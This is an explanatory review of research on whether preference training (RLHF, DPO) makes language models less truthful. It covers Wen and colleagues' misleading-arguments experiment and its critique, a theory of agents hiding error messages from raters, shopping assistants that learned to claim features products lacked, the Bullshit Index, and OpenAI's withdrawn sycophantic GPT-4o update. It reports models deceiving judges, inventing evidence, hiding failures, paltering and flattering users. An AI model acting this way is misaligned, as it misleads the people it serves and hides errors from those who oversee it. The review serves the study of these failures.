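Multiple-choice TruthfulQA also has a flaw that could inflate scores. Its creators wrote many of the wrong answers as paraphrases of one another to help with marking free-form answers, so when all the options appear together, a model can often find the right one by picking the odd one out. In the question about the living and the dead, for example, three of the four options are paraphrases of the claim that more people are alive now, and only the correct option contradicts it.

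The test's creators have since released a version with two options for each question, one true and one false, and recommend it over the old one. They found that nearly all models did better with two options than with the full list, and concluded that the models were probably not exploiting the shortcut much. But guessing is also easier with two options, which weakens this evidence. A model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 80% with two options and 68% with five, so a model could make some use of the shortcut and still do better on the new version. The old scores may be roughly right, but a capable model that sees all the options could use the shortcut in future.

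A high score has also become harder to interpret. When TruthfulQA was new, larger models often did worse on it because they had learned more of the misconceptions in their training text. Among recent models, the most capable ones often score highest, and even models without preference training seem to improve with size. Chat models still do substantially better than models of similar general ability that have only been pretrained, which suggests that post-training as a whole makes models more truthful on these questions. But post-training now includes much more than preference comparisons, and developers may have used TruthfulQA or similar questions to guide it.

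Newer tests avoid some of these problems. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, asks short factual questions and records each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Developers can therefore tell whether a model makes fewer mistakes because it answers more questions correctly or because it declines more of them. Testing a model with SimpleQA before and after training on comparisons would show whether the training made it guess more often, which a single accuracy score cannot show. SimpleQA would still measure only truthfulness. Developers would need a test such as MASK, which compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions, to find out whether the model had started to give answers it treats as false.

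## A reading-comprehension experiment and its failed replication

TruthfulQA compares a model's answers with the facts, but it doesn't show whether people would notice a false answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, and found that RLHF led people to accept more wrong answers but hardly improved the models' accuracy. Three other researchers later found that much of the reading-comprehension training had been done without the texts the questions were about. When they supplied the texts and made some other changes, training made the model more accurate.

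### The tasks and the judges

The reading task came from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Hired writers read each text in full before writing questions about it. The texts average 5,159 tokens (words and word fragments). On about half of the questions, most annotators who had only 45 seconds chose a wrong option. Without a time limit, the majority answer of three people was right 93.5% of the time.

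Wen and colleagues kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong answer from each question's four options. The model had to choose one and argue for it. Their second task used programming problems from APPS. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

The human study took 150 hours. For QuALITY, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to study the text, the two options and the model's argument, and decide which option was right. For APPS, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. The judges did not know whether an answer came from a model before or after RLHF. Wen and colleagues started with 45 readers and 20 students and dropped those who did badly in a training round, including readers who simply agreed with the model, so the remaining judges were probably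 harder to fool than typical raters.

### Three sources of reward

Both models went through SFT and then PPO. Wen and colleagues trained the reading model, Llama-2-7B, in two separate runs with different reward models. One reward model was trained on people's verdicts on individual answers and arguments, and the other on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one.

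The programming model's reward came from passing the two easiest tests for each problem, not from human feedback. These tests were meant to imitate a quick human check, since judges in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with the judges' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between judges.

Only the Chatbot Arena run used pairwise comparisons, so it is the most relevant of the three to the effects of forced choice.

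### More wrong answers accepted

The table shows how the judges' verdicts changed after RLHF. An error is either accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a correct one, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that judges accepted.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, individual verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
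| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues write in their abstract that the false positive rate increased by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. These figures are percentage points, and in relative terms judges accepted wrong answers about 59% and 62% more often than before. The QuALITY increase comes from the run with individual verdicts. In the run with Chatbot Arena comparisons, it was 23.5 points.

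The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, about 100 in each setting. A change in which questions the model got wrong therefore cannot affect the comparison between the rates before and after.

If the model's accuracy stayed the same, nearly all the extra approval in the Chatbot Arena run went to wrong answers. Approving a wrong answer raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while approving a right answer raises the approval rate and lowers the error rate. Approved wrong answers therefore increased by half the sum of the two changes, or (9.4 + 7.4) / 2 = 8.4 in every hundred answers, and approved right answers increased by only 1.

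Error rates rose for 71% of readers with the individual verdicts, 76% of readers with Chatbot Arena and 90% of the students, so a few gullible judges cannot explain the result. The judges also put in no less effort after RLHF. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after, and students spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs (558 seconds compared with 540).

After RLHF, the model defended its wrong answers better. On a question about open-access publishing, it supported a wrong answer with invented quotations full of statistics, and a judge wrote that the statistics showed the answer was right. The model had also invented evidence before RLHF, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and in some arguments the model started by defending one option and ended by defending the other. On one programming problem, the trained model's program passed all the tests that the judge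 wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained both models with a reward for being correct. Accuracy rose and the false positive rate increased much less, which supports their view that the flawed rewards caused the problem. However, rewarding only the right answer removed any incentive to argue persuasively, and judges in the reading task often found the resulting arguments unconvincing and chose "not sure".

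### The missing story

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025) began as a project to build on the experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll ran the experiment's code with the Chatbot Arena reward and got the same pattern: the reward model's scores rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. Then they noticed that each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original model had chosen B 88.5% of the time even before PPO.

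They found a likely reason in the code, which cut each story to fit a limit of 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average story's length, although Llama 2 could read up to 4,096. They then asked GPT-4o whether each shortened story still contained enough information to answer the question, and for about 86–88% of questions it did not. GPT-4o was fairly reliable at this, since it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly from the full stories.

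The cut left the model little room to improve. It started at about 52% accuracy, and answering every answerable question correctly while guessing on the rest would have raised that to only about 56–57%. The lack of improvement is therefore weak evidence about RLHF.

The reward models received none of the story, so they could score how an argument sounded but could not tell an accurate quotation from an invented one. Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper never mentions this. A table in the paper's appendix does omit the story from the reward models' inputs, but it also omits it from the trained model's inputs, even though that model received part of the story. A reader could easily take both omissions for shorthand.

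The missing text also limits what the experiment can show about honesty. A model that had seen a tenth of the story would have had no belief about the right answer to most of the questions. Its arguments on those questions could mislead a reader without contradicting anything it believed, so they would not be lies as the MASK benchmark defines them.

It is also unclear whether the programming model had any internal sign that its programs were wrong. Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity, using a method that works almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. The method did little better than chance here, perhaps because there was no such sign or perhaps because it missed the sign.

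The critique weakens the programming result less. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this training, but in a forum version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. However, the programming result has the least bearing on comparisons, because its reward came from automatic tests.

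### Training with the full story

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena run, giving both the trained model and the reward model the full story. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They also rewrote the prompts and made the model give its reasoning before its answer. In a further run, they kept the other changes but again withheld parts of the story.

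| Run | Story | Accuracy before and after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Short extract for the model, none for the reward model | about 52% → 50% |
| All changes | Full story for both | 49% → 72% |
| All changes except the story | Same as in the original | stayed near chance |

The critique gives two sets of accuracy figures for the run with all changes. One note gives 49% before PPO and 72% afterwards, while the appendix describes a rise from 36% to 70% during training. Guessing between two options gives 50%, so 36% is too low to reflect reading ability alone.

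This is probably because the model often failed to finish its answer. Chandna and colleagues report that incomplete responses became more common early in training, because the model had to write its reasoning first and sometimes ran out of space. A model that guessed every answer but completed only 72% of them would score 36%. The 49% is therefore probably the better starting point, which makes the improvement about 23 points. The larger gain of 34 points seems to include learning to finish an answer.

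The new prompts, which told the reward model to judge whether the answer was correct and to distrust any quotation that did not match the story word for word, may also have helped. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that language model judges tend to accept whatever they read unless carefully instructed. With their first prompts, a judge trusted unverified quotations as much as verified ones. But the new prompts were not enough by themselves, since accuracy stayed near chance when the story was missing.

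That last run supports the critique less than Chandna and colleagues suggest. Because accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, they say that reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward is meant to encourage, had already disappeared. But Wen and colleagues claimed that people approved more answers while accuracy barely improved, and a rising reward with flat accuracy fits that claim.

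The run also conflicts with the critique's statement that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. By the critique's definition, the hacking stopped while the information was still missing, so the new model or new prompts must have made some difference. The original fall of about two points may also have been due to chance.

Chandna and colleagues also reran only one of the three settings, partly because each run needed eight expensive processors for about three days. They had no human judges, so they could not measure false positives. The improved model was still wrong on 28% of questions, and people might have found those wrong answers more convincing than before. The "failed replication" therefore did not find harm under a changed setup, and the original human results still describe what happened under the original one.

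The two reading runs also cannot separate the effects of withholding the full story from the trained model, which needed it to find the answer, and from the reward model, which needed it to check the answer. Neither team tried giving the full story to the trained model alone. That test would be closest to the theory of raters who see only part of the facts, and it would show whether a model that can find the truth still learns to argue for something else.

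### The reply

Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They had left out the story to imitate real raters, who do not have time to check a long article for every answer. They also said that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that companies without the resources of OpenAI or Anthropic may have to do it. They still considered the misleading behaviour unintended, because they had not told the model to deceive anyone or directly rewarded it for doing so.

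The reply has some merit. Raters often judge answers about documents they haven't read, and a reward model trained on their choices could learn to value persuasive wording. Even with the story in front of them, the readers in this study misjudged more than 40% of the answers before RLHF. Part of that figure comes from counting "not sure" as a rejection, but the three-minute limit clearly made the task hard.

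However, a rater with little time to read a story still gives labels that contain some information about truth. In the tests by Pang and colleagues, five annotators with 45 seconds each answered every four-option question, and a majority chose the right option on about half of the questions. If all five had guessed independently, a majority would have been right on only about 10% of questions. A reward model without the story can lose most of the information in such labels, because it lacks the text that made one answer better supported than another.

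The defence also does not fit the run with individual verdicts very well. Wen and colleagues say those verdicts came from people who were asked to do their best and had no time limit. These people came from the study by Khan and colleagues, where judges did not have the full story either but could see which quotations a checker had verified. The reward model trained on their verdicts had neither the story nor the checker.

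Given the reply, the experiment is better evidence of what can happen when a reward ignores the facts than of how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. The paper, however, says that the problem arises from "standard, innocuous practices". One commenter on the forum objected that other researchers had cited the paper as a natural example of misleading behaviour without knowing about the missing text.

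### Choosing without the story

The format of the feedback seems to have mattered little in this experiment. False positives rose by 24.1 points after training with the reward model that learned from individual verdicts, and by 23.5 with the one that learned from comparisons. The two reward models differed in other ways, including the topics of their training data, but neither had access to the story.

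Forced choices can still make such a lack of information worse. Suppose a rater has to compare two answers about a story she has not seen, and nothing in their wording suggests which is true. She will pick the true answer half the time, so her label will carry no information about truth. When both answers in a pair are false, a reward model can still learn about truth from other pairs, but it cannot learn about truth from any pair if the rater never sees the stories.

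In the two-feature example, if raters recognise the truth in 50% of pairs, truth gets a weight of ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0. If they still pick the more confident answer 80% of the time when the answers differ in confidence, the weight on confidence stays at 1.386. The reward model then predicts that a confident falsehood will beat a hedged truth 80% of the time, up from 63% when raters recognised the truth in 70% of pairs. With β = 0.1, the optimal solution multiplies the odds of the falsehood against the hedged truth by about a million, up from 220.

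If raters could answer "cannot tell", developers could leave those pairs out of the reward model's training data. The reward model would learn nothing about truth from them, but it would not learn to favor confidence either. This would help only if raters noticed that they could not tell and had no reason to hide it. The judges in the original study had a "not sure" option, yet after RLHF the readers accepted more wrong answers with full confidence.

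The payments made "not sure" a poor choice for the students. It paid $2, the same as a wrong verdict given with 75% confidence, while a correct verdict at that confidence paid $4. A verdict given with certainty paid $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, so a student who had no idea would earn an average of $5 by guessing and claiming to be certain. Wen and colleagues chose the payments partly to discourage "not sure", and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability. Such payments make the task close to a forced choice, even though students could still answer "not sure".

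## Shopping-advice experiments in which raters could not check the facts

The reward models in the reading-comprehension experiment were not given the stories, and the researchers still disagree about whether that was a flaw. In many everyday uses of a chatbot, the person judging an answer also lacks the information needed to check it, and this is unavoidable. A shopper asks an assistant about a television because it has the product details and she does not, so she has to judge its advice mostly from the advice itself. Researchers at Princeton and Berkeley trained assistants on judgements of this type, and the assistants learned to claim features that the products did not have.

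### A rater who sees only the log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, had already explained why this might happen. They changed the usual theory of RLHF by assuming that the rater sees only part of what happened. She still cares about what really happened, and she still chooses between two options according to the Bradley-Terry formula. But she now judges each option by its average value across the possibilities consistent with what she sees, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Lang and colleagues prove that training then favors whatever looks best to her, which may not be what is actually best.

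In their main example, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The rater reads a log of the agent's work, and the agent can add a short command that keeps error messages out of the log. In one setting, a failed CUDA installation costs 5 points, a failure that the agent has hidden costs 6, and not trying costs nothing. If the log does not mention CUDA, the rater cannot tell whether the agent never tried or failed and hid it. Suppose she gives each explanation a 50% chance. The silent log is then worth this much to her:

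0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−6) = −3

A log with a visible error is worth −5, so she prefers the hidden failure to the visible one, even though the hidden failure is really one point worse. If we treat these values as Bradley-Terry scores, she picks the hidden failure 88% of the time.

Both television answers in this pair are false, and the rater prefers the worse one. The forced format does not cause this mistake, because the rater thinks one log is better. She would have no reason to choose "tie" or "cannot tell", and she would make the same mistake if she scored each log separately.

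A more suspicious rater would remove the incentive to hide errors. If she thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 5/6, or about 83%, the silent log looks worse to her than the open failure. But suspicion can also lead the agent to act worse. If CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, the agent should not try to install it. A rater who thinks a hidden failure is 90% likely gives a value of −5.4 to the silent log that results from not trying, so training favors an agent that openly attempts the installation and usually fails. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the agent gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. They use the term deceptive inflation for an agent that improves its apparent performance by making the rater overestimate it more.

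They prove that at least one of these faults must appear if training settles on behaviour that looks best without being best. The reason is short:

apparent value − true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

Replacing the best behaviour with the best-looking one raises the apparent value and lowers the true value. The difference (apparent minus true) therefore increases, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. The result also applies to DPO. It assumes unlimited comparisons and does not predict how often the best-looking behaviour will differ from the best.

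The rater's beliefs about the agent must also lag behind its behaviour. If she knew exactly how it behaved, an agent that always hid its failures would gain nothing, because she would assume a failure whenever it reported nothing. Lang and colleagues consider such knowledge unrealistic. A reward model makes the problem worse because it stays fixed at the raters' level of suspicion when they gave feedback, while the agent goes on changing. Developers could correct for the raters' beliefs if they knew them, but nobody has a list of what real raters suspect. When Lang and colleagues tried this correction with simulated raters whose beliefs they had set themselves, training found the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had not.

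An agent can hide an error message without saying anything false. Lang and colleagues deliberately left out agents that report on their own results, such as one that manages a user's savings and assures the user they are growing. A shopping assistant is more like the savings agent, because most of what the customer knows about the product comes from the assistant.

### An assistant with a product list

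In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop with ten types of product, including televisions and laptops. In each scenario, the customer had three options and needed one particular feature, such as 8K resolution. The assistant had a list for each option showing whether each of eight features was present, absent or not specified. The customer could not see these lists, but in some scenarios she could see the prices.

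Liang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, as both the customer and the judge. They gave it conversations with the assistants of two stores and asked, "Which store's service do you find more satisfactory?", with no option for a tie. They collected 11,000 of these comparisons, kept 1,000 for validation, and used the rest to train Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B as shop assistants. They call this training RLHF, although no person supplied a label.

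They also scored how well each customer really did. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product without the required feature scored −1. If the product had the feature, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid. Paying $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

During training, satisfaction rose and this measure of utility fell. In one example, the customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The cheapest one listed as 8K in the assistant's information cost $1,438. The list gave no resolution for a $1,010 model, but the trained assistant told the customer that it had 8K, and she bought it.

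The judge's preference for such an assistant is understandable. One store says it has what the customer wants for $1,010, and the other says she must pay $1,438. If the judge has no reason to trust one store more than the other, the first makes the better offer. Nothing in the conversation would lead the judge to press a "cannot tell" button, since both stores sound certain.

### The same comparison after the purchase

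Liang and colleagues then delayed the judge's choice between the two stores until the simulated customer had decided what to buy and a model had simulated what happened next, such as the customer discovering that the new television did not have 8K resolution. They call this method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

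| Training method | When the judge compared the stores | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Right after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought a product that lacked the feature they needed. They would have done better to leave the shop, which scores 0. The hindsight score was 0.18. Even a perfect assistant would have scored below 1, because in some scenarios no option had the required feature.

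This is the clearest evidence so far that what raters can check matters more than the format they use. The judge chose one of two stores in every condition, and letting it learn the outcome was enough to turn a harmful assistant into a mildly useful one. The experiment does not rule out harm from the forced format, because Liang and colleagues did not test a judge that could decline to choose. But adding that option alone would still leave a judge that believed the assistant.

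The simulated outcomes did not have to be very accurate. When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model, utility after PPO was still 0.12. They explain that errors in the simulation do not depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant cannot raise its reward by encouraging them. Whether a television has 8K resolution is easy to simulate, but the consequences of medical or financial advice may depend on events years later, and they concede that such cases would need a more elaborate method.

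The results also depend on which outcomes the judge sees. In most of the hindsight runs, the judge learned only about the product the customer had bought. In one scenario, a customer asked for the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended one at $950 and said it was the only option that met her requirement, though another with adjustable racks cost $770. This claim was false, though Liang and colleagues describe it as withholding information. The customer got her adjustable racks, so the judge had no reason to penalize the recommendation.

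### People in the shop

Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people in the United States to shop with two DPO-trained versions of Llama-3-8B. Each participant asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, gave a second rating, and chose whether to keep or return the product.

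| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The assistant trained on immediate judgements misled real people as well as simulated ones. Participants' first ratings of it had no detectable relationship to how well their purchases turned out, whereas higher first ratings of the assistant trained with hindsight went with better purchases. The reported p-values, such as 4 × 10⁻⁸ for utility, exaggerate the certainty, because there were only ten scenarios and participants in the same scenario saw replies written in advance by the same model. Still, the hindsight version did consistently better across scenarios, so the direction of the effect is probably right.

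The first row of the table is evidence against the theory that people reward this behaviour. In the simulation with Llama-2-7B, assistants trained on immediate judgements got ratings equivalent to about 4.9 out of 5, compared with about 3.7 or 3.8 for those trained on hindsight judgements. Real people at first rated the two assistants almost the same. If people had supplied the training labels, training might have encouraged false claims much less.

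On the other hand, people who see two stores side by side may notice differences that separate ratings miss. Liang and colleagues tested this on ten scenarios from the training set, with 30 people choosing between the stores in each, and the majority agreed with Llama-3.1-70B all ten times. This is encouraging, but a judge that matched the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about one time in twenty. Majorities are also more consistent than the single raters who usually supply preference labels.

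### Tests outside the shop

The researchers then gave the assistants general tests of truthfulness, without any further training. On the two-option version of TruthfulQA, the assistants trained with hindsight did better than those trained on immediate judgements, though the comparison was published only as a chart without exact scores. Figures from two other tests are available for Llama-3-8B. In HaluEval, a model judges whether a text contains made-up information, and TrustLLM includes several tasks in which a model might make something up.

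| Test | Before training | Immediate judgements | After the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, questions and answers | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 58% | 57% | 62% |
| HaluEval, summaries | 58% | 51% | 60% |
| TrustLLM, average of four tasks | 44% | 43% | 50% |

Training on immediate judgements lowered all four scores, but two fell by only one point, and the scores are reported without margins of error. The two HaluEval scores fell by seven points. However, every HaluEval question has a yes-or-no answer, so the score of an assistant that had only become more inclined to give one of the two answers would also drift toward 50%. The training therefore did much less damage outside the shopping task than within it.

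### Claims that stopped following the list

Largely the same team examined the trained assistants more closely in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, in which the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no entry for it in the assistant's list. A language model classified each reply by whether the assistant said the feature was present, said it was absent, or expressed uncertainty. The table shows how often the assistants said it was present.

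| What the assistant's list said | Llama-3-8B, before and after training | Llama-2-7B, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 76.5% → 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 22.3% → 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 18.8% → 70.9% |

When the list did not specify the feature, Llama-3-8B expressed uncertainty 62.3% of the time before training and 9.7% of the time afterwards. This is the bluffing expected from the two-feature example. The last row shows a more serious honesty problem, because the assistant had the correct answer in its prompt and told the customer the opposite.

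After training, a "yes" from the assistant gave customers much weaker evidence that a product had a feature. Llama-3-8B had been 7.4 times as likely to claim a feature that was present as one that was absent, but after training it was only 1.4 times as likely. A "no" remained good evidence that a feature was absent. The trained assistant denied 25.8% of absent features and only 1.2% of present ones, so its denials were at least as reliable as before.

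### The Bullshit Index

The paper's title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true. To measure this indifference, Liang and colleagues compare the probability p that a model privately gives to a statement with its public claim y, which is 1 if it says the statement is true and 0 if it says it is false:

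Bullshit Index = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here r(p, y) is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. It is calculated by subtracting the average p for statements the model calls false from the average p for those it calls true, then dividing the result by the standard deviation of p and multiplying by √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of statements the model calls true. The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 if the two are unrelated.

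For example, suppose an assistant privately gives four products probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 of having a feature. Four ways of answering the customer give these results:

| Claims about the four products | Correlation | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no, no | 1 | 0 |
| No, no, yes, yes | −1 | 0 |
| Yes, no, yes, no | 0 | 1 |
| Yes, yes, yes, no | 0.58 | 0.42 |

An assistant that always says the opposite of what it believes scores 0 on the index, because its answers still depend on its beliefs. A low index therefore does not prove honesty, as Liang and colleagues point out. If the assistant says "yes" to everything, the index cannot be calculated, because there are no denials to compare.

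After training on immediate judgements, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). This rise does not establish indifference in Frankfurt's sense. The assistant in the last row of the example might not care about the truth, or it might know which product lacks the feature and lie to make a sale. Either explanation fits its answers and its index of 0.42. The trained shop assistants mostly erred in the direction that pleased customers, so selective lying would explain their index just as well as indifference would.

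### Lost honesty or lost knowledge

Liang and colleagues argue that the assistants' beliefs were still accurate but had less influence on what the assistants said. To estimate a model's beliefs, they asked it directly whether the product had the feature and measured the probability it gave to the first word of its reply. After training, the assistants claimed features much more often even when this probability was low.

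That reading is plausible because the facts were in the assistant's prompt, so it did not need to recall them, and before training both models had claimed fewer than one in five of the absent features. Training on 10,000 comparisons about shop service seems unlikely to have destroyed their ability to read a list of facts.

The measurements are less conclusive than the argument. The belief question allowed only "yes" or "no", while the coding of the assistant's public claims also allowed "uncertain". If the list did not specify a feature, a model with no opinion still had to favour one answer, and the index would count that as a belief. Preference training also changes the probabilities of words, so a shift in the first word of an answer might reflect a new habit rather than a new belief. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.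 Their chart compares beliefs with claims, but to rule out lost knowledge, one would also want to know whether the beliefs matched the product list as well after training as before. The fall on HaluEval is a small reason to suspect that knowledge was lost, since that test only requires a model to recognise made-up information and involves no customer.

Even if this interpretation is correct, it may not apply widely. The assistants had 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and their training rewarded only the satisfaction of a simulated customer. Commercial developers combine many rewards, including some for correct answers. The prompt also supplied the relevant facts in a short list, so the experiment cannot show how preference training affects a model's handling of facts it has to recall.

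Liang and colleagues also used a language model to check for empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). All four became more common in the shop after training. The largest reported increases were 57.8% for paltering and 55.6% for unverified claims, probably in percentage points. On a broader set of 2,400 conversations with other kinds of assistant, the increases ranged from 7.9% to 9.9%.

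In one example of paltering, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before training, the assistant named the two options that had one. Afterwards, it recommended a third as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement" and praised its price, without mentioning that the list did not specify its filter. A test like TruthfulQA, which fails an answer only for asserting something literally false, would pass that recommendation. Yet paltering was associated with the worst purchases, with a drop in utility of 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards when it appeared in a conversation.

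Ten people judged each reply, and they barely agreed on these categories. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.03 for weasel words to 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims. The language model matched the majority in 70% to 90% of cases, but with so little agreement the majority view is an unreliable standard. In a second study, people read the model's reasons and then agreed with its verdicts about 90% of the time or more, but the reasons may well have swayed them. The counts of false claims are more reliable, because deciding whether an assistant said that a television has 8K resolution takes much less judgement than deciding whether it used weasel words.

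### Whether preference training makes indifference inevitable

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that training on raters' preferences makes a model indifferent to truth. In his account, raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which encodes truth, so the model learns to seem reliable whether or not its answers are true. He does not need to assume that the model intends to deceive anyone, because the indifference lies in what the training rewards.

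DeVilling also distinguishes calibration from candour. A well-calibrated model might assign an answer a 60% probability and still state it to the user without qualification. Better calibration would not by itself close the gap that the Bullshit Index measures, because the model's statements could still differ from the probabilities it assigns.

DeVilling's claim that truth has no influence is too strong. Crowdworkers in Sharma's study mostly chose corrections over misconceptions, and clinicians almost always chose the answer they had rated more accurate. InstructGPT's raters seem to have rewarded caution when instructed to. The hindsight experiment is a stronger counterexample because the judge was still choosing the service it found more satisfactory, and nobody told it to reward honesty. Once it knew the outcome, its satisfaction roughly tracked the truth. DeVilling's argument better describes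 training in which raters cannot detect falsehoods, and in that case it agrees with the theory of Lang and colleagues.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began removing it on April 28. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback from users and called the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

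According to OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Together with other changes, this weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thinks user feedback probably made the problem worse because it can favor agreeable replies.

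This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs data. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and more recent information, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI does not say what the main reward was based on. If it drew on paid comparisons, those comparisons helped restrain the sycophancy.

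Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are not forced choices, because a user can mark a reply as bad without naming a better one, or not rate it. The withdrawal is therefore evidence that feedback can make a model less honest even when it doesn't force a choice.

In some respects, users' ratings are worse than paid comparisons. Users see no second reply that might reveal what is wrong with the first, whereas Sharma's crowdworkers saw a correction. A developer can tell paid raters to value accuracy and drop those who ignore the instructions, but users apply their own standards, and the data include only those who choose to rate. Users are also judging replies about their own plans and opinions, so agreement is more rewarding to them than to a stranger. However, Anthropic's crowdworkers also rated replies in their own conversations.

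Users sometimes find out whether the advice worked, which gives them an advantage over paid raters. For example, someone who has run a piece of code knows more about it than a contractor who has only read it. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a thumbs-up given straight after a pleasant reply has the same weakness as the shopper's first rating, because the user may not yet know whether the advice worked.

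The checks before release had the same weakness, because they relied partly on the kind of judgement that had helped to train the model. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. In such trials, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because the users' response was good. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat such problems as grounds for stopping a release.

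OpenAI also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This resembles the hindsight method, but it depends on users learning how things turned out. Unlike a shopper, who sees what she bought when she opens the box, a user whose mistaken belief ChatGPT has praised may never discover the mistake, in which case her later ratings will be as favorable as her first.

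## Training on pairs labelled for factual accuracy

Shoppers and ChatGPT users rewarded false claims partly because they could not check them. Developers can instead use a program to check the facts in each answer and label the more accurate one as preferred. Each pair still has one winner, so the results show whether the pairwise format does harm when the labels are based on accuracy. In most experiments, the trained models made fewer false claims, though several became less helpful, and an independent attempt to reproduce the gains only partly succeeded.

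### Counting false claims

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, labelled pairs with FActScore, an automatic measure that splits a text into short claims and checks each one:

score = claims that the source supports / all claims in the text

GPT-3.5 extracted the claims, and a small Llama model fine-tuned for fact-checking compared them with Wikipedia. The researchers sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. They compared every pair of answers to the same prompt, marked the one that scored higher for factual accuracy as preferred, and discarded ties. They then trained with DPO on the remaining pairs, at most 13,320 of biographies and 13,500 of medical answers.

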